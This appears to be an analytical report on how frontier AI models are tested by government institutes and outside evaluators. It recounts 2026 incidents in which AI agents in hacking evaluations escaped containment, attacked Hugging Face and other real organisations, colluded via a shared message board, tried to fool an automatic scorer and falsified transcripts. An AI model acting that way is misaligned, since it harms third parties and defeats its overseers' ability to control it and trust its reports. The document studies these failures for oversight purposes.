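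Independent tests suggest that the exchange has not brought members' safeguards to the same level. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) is a press release from a non-profit that received a grant in the fund's second round. It describes attacks that combined publicly documented jailbreak techniques against four leading models. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. It found none for Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 for xAI's Grok 4.5.

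By then Google had been part of the agreement for 16 months. Gemini might have done even worse without it, but since the techniques were public, a lack of information is unlikely to explain Gemini's result. A company that receives a warning may decide that a fix would block too many harmless requests. Google would also have needed engineers to build and test the defences, and the agreement doesn't provide any.

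## Government institutes as a shared testing service

A government can hire its own engineers to test every developer's models. The UK set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, later renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US opened a counterpart the same year. Taxpayers fund both. Neither institute sells models, so a developer can show an unreleased model to them more easily than to a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, did not show each other their unreleased models in 2025.

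The American institute, part of NIST, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### From agreement to publication

Testing before release begins when a developer voluntarily agrees to give the institute access to a model. Staff test the model until their access ends and report privately to the developer. The institute may then publish the results. In April 2024 the two institutes also agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff, according to UK AISI.

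The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together in December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives December 5 as the model's release date and December 18 as the date of the public summary. OpenAI had the findings before the release, but its customers used o1 for 13 days before they could read the findings.

The institutes ran separate tests in hacking, biology, and software and AI development. The US team had help from specialists at the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and two other government bodies. A private evaluator would struggle to arrange such help. Both teams compared o1 with four older models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

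The US and UK teams got opposite results when they compared o1's hacking ability with that of older models, so either result alone would have given readers a wrong or incomplete impression. The US team used 40 public challenges, of which o1 solved 45 percent and the best older model 35 percent. The UK team used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On those at "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36 percent and the best older model 46 percent.

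Ten percentage points on the American test is only four challenges, three of which were cryptography problems that no other model solved. NIST warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error. The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using software tools, so both teams adapted their set-ups. A version better at using tools might have scored higher.

### The same simulated network for every model

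By 2026 AISI was running rival models through one large test, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take full control of it. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026)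 gave the first count as 2 of 10, and AISI's later post does not explain the change.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise ranking. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37 percent of the time. A second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", gives better evidence of improvement, because the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and the first version had never finished it. These counts give no reason to prefer either GPT-5.5 or the first Mythos Preview.

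Even a rough tie was useful to know about because Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from general release, partly to give defenders time to prepare. Axios took the GPT-5.5 result as a sign that this head start was disappearing faster than expected. OpenAI could hardly have made the comparison itself without access to Mythos Preview, nor could Anthropic before GPT-5.5 was released. A shared tester can test both models on the same network with the same token limit, which avoids many of the differences in settings that made the two companies' 2025 exchange hard to interpret.

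Common tests also reveal trends. AISI uses a larger set of shorter hacking tasks to estimate how long a task models can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

To keep these results comparable, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, so the results understate what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length. The simulated networks have no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm, so 6 successes in 10 do not show how much risk a well-defended company faces.

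In July 2026 the UK and US institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on "The Last Ones". Kimi K3 finished in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes published these results a week after Kimi K3 came out and four days before Moonshot's deadline for making the model freely downloadable. They had tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, which normally requires the developer's help.

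### Money, people and machines

A brief search found no current official figure for the UK institute's budget, staff or computing power, but two comparisons with its American counterpart give a rough idea of the budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's, which implies about $80 million for the UK. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a loan, for an American total of about $15 million, and puts the UK figure at almost six times that, or just under $90 million. It also reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre.

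Several proposals would give the American centre more money. IFP estimates how much the centre would need for a minimal version of its duties and how much for all of them. NIST has presented the president's budget request for the 2027 fiscal year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* covers a House bill and the larger sum that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks is necessary.

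| Annual funding | US dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US centre, 2026 appropriation | 10 million | FedScoop |
| US centre, including the loan | about 15 million | IFP |
| House bill | 20 million | FedScoop |
| Minimal version of its duties | 26 million | IFP |
| President's request for 2027 | 28 million | NIST |
| UK institute, implied | 80 to 90 million | ABC News and Transformer |
| All of the US centre's duties | 84 million | IFP |
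| Obernolte's estimate | about 100 million | FedScoop |

IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that price, $15 million would pay for at most 43 people, with nothing left for computing power. IFP sets computing costs at 8 percent of spending on staff and overheads, or a little under $6 million in the $84 million version.

That is tiny compared with a developer's spending, but a single test can be fairly cheap to run. Ten attempts at "The Last Ones" use at most a billion tokens. If a million tokens cost $20 (an invented price), the ten attempts would cost at most $20,000, about as much as three weeks of one technical employee. People are also needed to design the network, draw out each model's best performance and read what it did, so staffing probably limits tests like this one more than the cost of tokens does.

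### Can the American centre test the newest models?

Reports say the centre lacks the money and technical capacity for the newest models, and they are right about the money. Its appropriation has stayed at $10 million for three years, while the models and the tests they need have changed enormously. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" and that specialists can easily earn more in private companies. IFP's $84 million figure is an advocate's estimate, based partly on interviews with evaluation organisations, but even its minimal version would cost well over the current $15 million.

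The claim about technical capacity is harder to accept as it stands. Transformer describes the centre's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. The centre has kept testing frontier models, apparently including Anthropic's Fable shortly before the government's export controls took that model offline in June. The joint work on Kimi K3 also shows that the centre's staff can take part in a demanding test.

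The centre probably can't test many models thoroughly at once. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American centre. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the centre's findings may have been secret.

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months after taking over, and in November the centre still had no permanent head. A bigger budget would help with hiring, but specialists might reasonably hesitate to join without knowing who will be in charge next year.

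### Sharing the work of building tests

An institute with a small staff can have a company build and run the tests. In February 2025 the American institute signed a research agreement with Scale AI, which builds testing tools for companies and governments. Scale AI promised that a developer would be able to test its model once and choose whether to share the results with a network of public institutes. If five institutes would each have needed a week of an engineer's time from the developer, one shared test might save four weeks.

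The first test from the partnership, DualChem, came out at least a year and a half later. Its 600 questions, which remain private, cover chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale has run the test on about 30 models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models were generally about 50 percent accurate and the best reached 67 percent. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The government chose the subject, and Scale supplied much of the capacity to build the test.

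Scale says it could easily build such tests for other fields, though it stands to gain from the work. One test in 18 months or more is slow, because a leading developer may release several models in that time.

The institutes also pool methods through their international network, which the UK coordinates, according to the UK government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's July 2026 guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to always score models' answers in the same way. It allows more flexibility in prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may understate what another can do. AISI's token limit is one way to handle this problem, and it suits measuring a trend. An evaluator that wants to know the most harm a model could do would have to raise the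 limit.

The guidance helps new evaluators with simpler work, such as choosing existing question sets and checking an automatic grader against human judgement. It does not cover how to build tests, and it leaves agents, attacks on safeguards and studies of how much a model helps a human user to other publications. Experienced staff are hardest to replace in those areas. The guidance also leaves open whether running a version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice.

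France's institute recommends that evaluators first identify the decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only where those find something, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). AISI has released a tool that stops a test once its estimates are precise enough. Each of these methods saves only a little work, but every evaluator can use them.

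### Access by consent

An institute's test needs the developer's consent, unlike an audit required by law, and developers can refuse or offer too little time. The American centre examines unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Transformer reports that nobody in the federal government or at these companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. The UK institute has no direct regulatory powers either, though it works closely with other parts of government.

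A June 2026 executive order made early access more formal but not compulsory. Security agencies set secret benchmarks for hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days with such a model before its first release to "trusted partners", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Thirty days include about 21 working days, just over the 20 that AEF-1 describes as a common minimum. But the order covers hacking and not biology, and the same official sets and applies the standard.

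Developers who consent to testing get free expertise and a finding they can show to customers, and refusing might lead to regulation. They also have reason to be cautious, since AISI reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### Who waits when releases coincide

AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, or about one every three and a half weeks, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But releases are unevenly spaced, and in spring 2026 AISI had GPT-5.5 and two versions of Mythos Preview to test within about a month. Neither institute seems to have published a rule for deciding which developer waits when releases overlap.

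The French institute's advice suggests an order for testing models. A model whose developer can still delay the launch should be tested before one already on sale, because the result can make more difference. A model about to become freely downloadable should get even higher priority, since nobody can withdraw it afterwards. A commercial evaluator might instead favour the client that pays most or has been with it longest. A public institute is better placed to rank models by danger, though a developer that loses its place in the queue may launch without the test.

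Governments also have their own priorities. The 2027 budget request for the American centre includes testing Chinese models and assessing AI progress, as well as work on American systems. If an important Chinese model and an American one are released in the same week, the centre's testers might be busy with the Chinese model when the American developer needs them.

### Secrecy

Keeping some information secret protects the tests. The UK institute withheld its biology findings on o1. Canada's institute recommends publishing as much as possible, except details that could help an attacker or let developers train on the test questions.

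Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the American centre from publishing its assessments. The centre's results on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, still appeared in July, but by August members of Congress were asking why other reports had stopped. One exception doesn't prove that the centre has a policy of publishing only on Chinese models, but if it did, neither customers nor the developers themselves could use its work to compare American developers.

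The centre's independence is also in doubt. ABC News reports that its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others hope that the centre will gain influence and money. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three senior officials. A White House official justified the plan by citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

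Developers can publish an institute's findings themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with AISI's. But the developer then chooses which findings its rivals see.

### The Alignment Project

The UK institute also runs a research fund, the Alignment Project, which pools money with donated computing power. In February 2026 it announced its first 60 projects, and new partners brought the total funding to £27 million. That would average £450,000 per project if it all went to the first 60. The total is more than twice the $12 million in the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund.

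Donated computing power may matter as much as money to some researchers. An academic who wants to train many versions of a model to see when deception appears could spend most of a grant on processors. The Superalignment team's experience suggests that a donation should specify how much processor time it includes and when that time will be available.

Such a fund would also be safer at a public institute than at the Frontier Model Forum, because the developers do not run the institute. The institute would be less independent if the fund relied on developers for money or machines, because they could decline to contribute again.

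## The 2026 testing incidents and the withdrawal of access

In 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations while developers and outside evaluators were testing the models' hacking ability. These tests are riskier than most because testers instruct the model to attack a target and often switch off the filters that would block an attack in the public version. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. After the break-ins, some developers and evaluators paused tests, and OpenAI also let outside investigators in.

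### Which tests went wrong

OpenAI ran the test behind the largest incident. In the second week of July, it set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on hacking tasks in what it believed was a sealed environment. Some escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had already communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

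OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In six of the 141,006 test runs it checked, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to a total of three organisations. In one run, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. All six runs involved the test environment of Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models' hacking ability for several developers. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a test built by Irregular.

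Two other developers had similar trouble with Irregular's tests. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4. Meta's model was supposed to attack a fictitious company but broke into a real one whose website had the same name, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported a separate incident in August. It had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, and another lab's models took the rest. Anthropic has confirmed that its Claude Mythos 5 was involved. The institute knows of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026).

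| Developer of the model | Who ran the test | How the model reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face attack) | OpenAI | Broke out of a closed environment |
| OpenAI (one website) | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake |
| Anthropic (four incidents) | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake |
| Meta (one company) | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake |
| OpenAI and Anthropic (19 actions) | UK institute | Connection opened on purpose |

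Press coverage has sometimes confused these incidents. Frenkel's New York Times article *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* places the Hugging Face attack among Irregular's tests, but OpenAI describes the two as separate. Google also disclosed an incident later than the other companies, but a brief search found no account of what happened or who ran the test.

### One mistake, several clients

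Irregular has about 45 employees, according to Frenkel, and its clients include three of the largest developers. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that investors valued Irregular at $450 million in September 2025.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on one test, in which the model had to help a dishonest employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name, and their checks failed to find a little-known real website that used it. The test environment was also connected to the internet. In a handful of runs, models targeted the real company instead of the simulated one. Irregular puts the rate of such incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and they usually happened hundreds of steps into a run. Irregular often has just 48 to 72 hours to finish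 a set of tests that includes thousands of simulations.

Irregular traces all the public disclosures to a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents came from a different scenario and only one involved a shared name. The open internet connection was common to all three. The Record notes that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents.

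The two companies divide the blame differently from Meta, which said that its contractor had wrongly allowed the access. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and lists checks that either could have made. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but Irregular's machines gave it access. Irregular now plans to agree on the set-up of each test with its customers and document it. An evaluator with several clients has to do this with each one, and a set-up that suits one client's instructions may be wrong for another's.

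None of the clients seems to have noticed the problem before late July, about six months after Anthropic's earliest known incident. Rare failures are easy to miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Irregular runs 20,000 simulations for each of three clients, that one in 10,000 goes wrong, and that each client reads a random 5 percent of its own transcripts. Each client then has two bad runs on average, and a client with exactly two has about a 10 percent chance of reading at least one. The chance that at least one of the three clients finds a bad run is about 26 percent. Sharing an evaluator therefore makes it more likely that somebody will discover a shared error, but the other clients benefit only if they hear about it.

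Anthropic notified Irregular, the evaluator it shared with OpenAI, on July 27, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. If the two developers had used different evaluators, OpenAI would have learned much less about its own tests from Anthropic's discovery.

Irregular's response also affected every client, including any whose own tests had never gone wrong. Irregular paused the evaluations involved. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that it then cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. Irregular considers internet access essential for some realistic tests because real attackers use the internet.

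A developer with a second evaluator might be able to move some tests there. METR (2026) reported on August 31 that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. But METR mainly measures how well models work on their own, so it could not simply take over Irregular's simulated break-ins. The UK institute's incident also shows that changing evaluators would not remove the danger. Its agents had a list of the networks they could attack but no clear rules for using the internet. The institute's security staff did notice the problem much sooner, detecting unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and they contained it within about an hour.

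### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began searching its transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes a brief pause in internal tests and a longer one in outside tests of unreleased models. Both kinds of test had resumed by then, so outside testers lost at most 39 days of testing.

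They came back to stricter conditions. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, including:

- running tests without internet access by default and checking this before each evaluation
- having the model look for weaknesses in the test environment beforehand, under close human supervision
- confirming that the task can be solved, since models often look for other routes when it can't
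- telling the model exactly what it may and may not attack
- monitoring each run continuously and ending it if the model breaks these limits

Anthropic follows the same practices in its own tests. They are sensible but take up evaluation capacity. If preparation takes one day, it uses a third to a half of an evaluator's 48 to 72 hours. A large evaluator can spread the work of building a monitor over many tests, but a small one that tests two models a year can't. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the extra work or offered in the post to pay for it.

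Anthropic said it paused testing because containment was poor. It had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment when it needed several layers of protection. The facts mostly support this explanation. Anthropic also stopped its internal tests, which it would have had no reason to do if it wanted to save its testers and machines for its own use. The internal tests restarted sooner, but Anthropic could install new monitoring on its own systems without waiting for an outside partner to do the same.

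Legal risk may have contributed to the halt, although Anthropic does not give it as a reason. Once Anthropic knew that Claude might have broken into strangers' systems, it would have found another break-in much harder to defend. It also had reason to expect political criticism. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, later complained in a letter that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The letter cites the August 31 post, so it can't have caused the halt.

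The pause did not cover every outside test of Claude. On July 25, two days after Anthropic stopped its own tests, the UK institute began the evaluation of Mythos 5 that went wrong. Anthropic described the outside pause as covering only unreleased models, and partners already had access to Mythos 5. The danger was much the same, since the institute was also running the model without cyber safeguards. If Anthropic had warned other evaluators on July 23, the institute might have checked its instructions first, though Anthropic did not yet know what had gone wrong.

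Anthropic also paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in simulated environments and is rewarded for succeeding. It suspended the higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built a filter to detect escape attempts. Most of this training had resumed by August 31, but some environments were still awaiting human review. The pause delayed Anthropic's own work and took nothing from outsiders, so it is better evidence of concern about hazards than of hoarding. It also shows that a shortage of reviewers can keep a developer from using its processors as planned.

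Newer models still pose this hazard. In Anthropic's simulated version of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that simulation results may not carry over to the real world, but a rate anywhere near 30 percent would be a good reason to keep test environments closed.

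### The 150 engineers

Anthropic's best-known transfer of staff came before the July incidents and was not a response to them, although the company described it in its August 31 post. In April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from training new models to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

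Anthropic needed these engineers itself. It cites the growing number of agents working inside the company and the likelihood that well-resourced attackers would try to steal Mythos. The engineers came from product work, so nothing suggests that Anthropic would otherwise have lent them to anyone. But the move gives a sense of how many people a large developer can reassign, since it involved more than three times as many people as Irregular employs.

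Anthropic admits that the effort still missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had greatly strengthened its own systems while its models were running without cyber safeguards on a partner's poorly configured machines. Anthropic says that measures such as carefully checking internet connections before a test could have prevented the incidents. A few of the 150 engineers might have done more good at Irregular than at Anthropic, and their work would have protected OpenAI and Meta as well.

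That would have required Irregular to let one client's engineers inspect an environment it also used for that client's competitors. Clean teams, like those Brundage and colleagues recommend for auditors, might have made this acceptable. Neither company seems to have discussed the idea publicly.

### OpenAI's restrictions on itself

The evaluators themselves stopped tests of OpenAI's models. Irregular paused its tests, and the UK institute ended the evaluations related to its incident. OpenAI did not announce a halt to outside testing in its August 4 statement. It promised to review how it agreed on the scope of such tests and handled requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It also promised to bring evaluators, government institutes and other developers together to improve shared practices.

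OpenAI's own restrictions applied mainly to internal work. It shut down and encrypted the research model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and barred its own researchers from using it. It then paused some of its internal work on Astra on August 7. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28.

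OpenAI said it restricted Astra because its security had to match what the model might be able to do. Like Anthropic when it paused training, OpenAI was denying itself the resource, at considerable commercial cost. Its own needs may also have mattered, because it was expanding its tests of Astra at the same time and had less staff time to offer anyone else. The reserve calculation would lead a developer to hold more back in this situation, but no evidence shows that OpenAI refused an outside evaluator for that reason.

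Legal motives are harder to separate from safety here, because measures such as keeping a dangerous model switched off protect other companies and also protect OpenAI from having to explain a second attack. Hugging Face reported the first attack to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI's models were involved. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record expected the incident to raise questions about liability.

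Some readers of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the report by OpenAI's outside investigators, suspect that OpenAI closed the research model to everyone partly to protect research secrets. This is speculation, but OpenAI did remove some details of the model's training from the report, citing intellectual property. The closure also prevented the investigators from running the model to find out why it had behaved as it did.

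### Three investigators and six days

OpenAI kept that model to itself but opened many of its records. On July 29 it agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, investigate the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate.

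The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had set up. Nine OpenAI researchers talked to them in some depth, although staff time was scarce because OpenAI was still conducting its own investigation and preparing Astra for release. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

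OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices, a total of 18 working days. At the $350,000 a year that IFP estimates for a technical employee, that time would cost about $25,000, or one-sixteenth of the value of the computing. The real gap is likely to be smaller, because the investigators also worked elsewhere and the credits probably cost OpenAI less than their list price. Still, few non-profits could afford such an investigation unless the company under investigation supplied the computing power.

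Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The permitted method could not break into an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the target programs, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, the agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but treated helping the other agents as a reason to take part.

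About 7 percent of the transcripts contained some falsified records of what the agent had done. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the reasoning they saw about altering transcripts was aimed at the scorer rather than at people. They could not rule out subtler falsification. Three people could not have read everything in six days, so they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. A different model would have been a useful check.

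### Who set the limits

OpenAI set the period to be examined, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from the last week. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched ones that the investigators had described in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or how well OpenAI had responded. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that only OpenAI's report covered the events before and after the attack. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's account of the warnings OpenAI had missed, although an outsider's judgement would have been especially valuable there.

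OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a mutually agreed description of it in the text. They said it had not. This seems a good safeguard for readers, because a company that hides an important finding then has to accept a public warning that something is missing.

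Critics on LessWrong objected that the team was too small and its questions too narrow. One argued that the report could not count as independent, because OpenAI could edit it and METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice. The criticism is more convincing about what the investigators were free to ask than about what they found, since the report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI and lists its own limitations.

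OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so secrecy could no longer prevent a scandal, and a report from outsiders would be more credible than one from OpenAI alone. OpenAI says it also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help check its understanding of the incident. A company may be less willing to invite investigators when nobody else knows about an incident.

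Anthropic has since given METR broader terms for investigating its four incidents, under an eight-week agreement that can be extended. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. This was an early step towards the embedded access that both companies later promised.

The agreement was useful even before METR began its work. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident in a set that their July search had missed. Anthropic then extended its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other incidents as serious. It also withdrew its earlier view that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After further tests, Anthropic concluded that its models had tended to disregard evidence that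 they were on the real internet, and that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements that they were in a simulation.

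## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the attack on Hugging Face. Evaluators who work inside a company all year could look for problems before they cause an incident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this on September 12, 2026, in an essay that urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. He wanted embedded evaluators at the leading developers and named METR as a suitable one, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic, and spoke of "employee-like access", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

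That phrase leaves open what evaluators could see and publish. Employees of a large company differ widely in what they can see, and few of them may publish what they find. An evaluator with inside access but no right to publish would be of little use to anyone outside the company.

On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum, the body behind the AEF-1 standard, proposed more exact terms in an open letter. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

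- The evaluators are independent and keep editorial control. The developer does not own or govern them, they have no other significant business with it, and no payment depends on what they find.
- Each developer takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access. The developer gets a limited time to redact, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Evaluators can also speak to its board directly.
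- The developer does not retaliate over unwelcome findings, and the evaluators' funding continues whatever they find.
- Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The exceptions are for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Some of the signatories work for evaluators, including the chief executive of Transluce and staff at METR and SecureBio. They know the work and would also benefit from better terms, so the list of conditions is partly a bargaining position. The fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation, but no condition protects employees who talk to them, and that gap soon mattered.

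### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. They have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

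The evaluators at Anthropic cannot access customer data, legally privileged communications or the architecture of its models. The first two exclusions are ordinary, but the third goes beyond what the AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows, since a model's architecture belongs to Anthropic and not to a customer. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it.

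The exclusion could matter for safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, knowing about the design would help evaluators judge how well Anthropic could monitor the model. METR's team might see the effects in transcripts without knowing the cause, and would then have to ask for an exception.

METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions of information in narrow categories the two sides defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This is a stronger version of the safeguard in the Hugging Face investigation, where the team could report that something important was missing.

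Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were worried about trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. On October 14, the day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access.

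METR takes no money from the large developers, though it uses their models for free. Six people would cost about $2.1 million a year at IFP's estimate for a technical employee, and METR has to raise that from other sources. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still doubt its independence because METR and Anthropic both have ties to the AI safety movement. An evaluator and a developer that share a view of AI's dangers may fail to question it, which could bias them towards alarm as easily as towards leniency.

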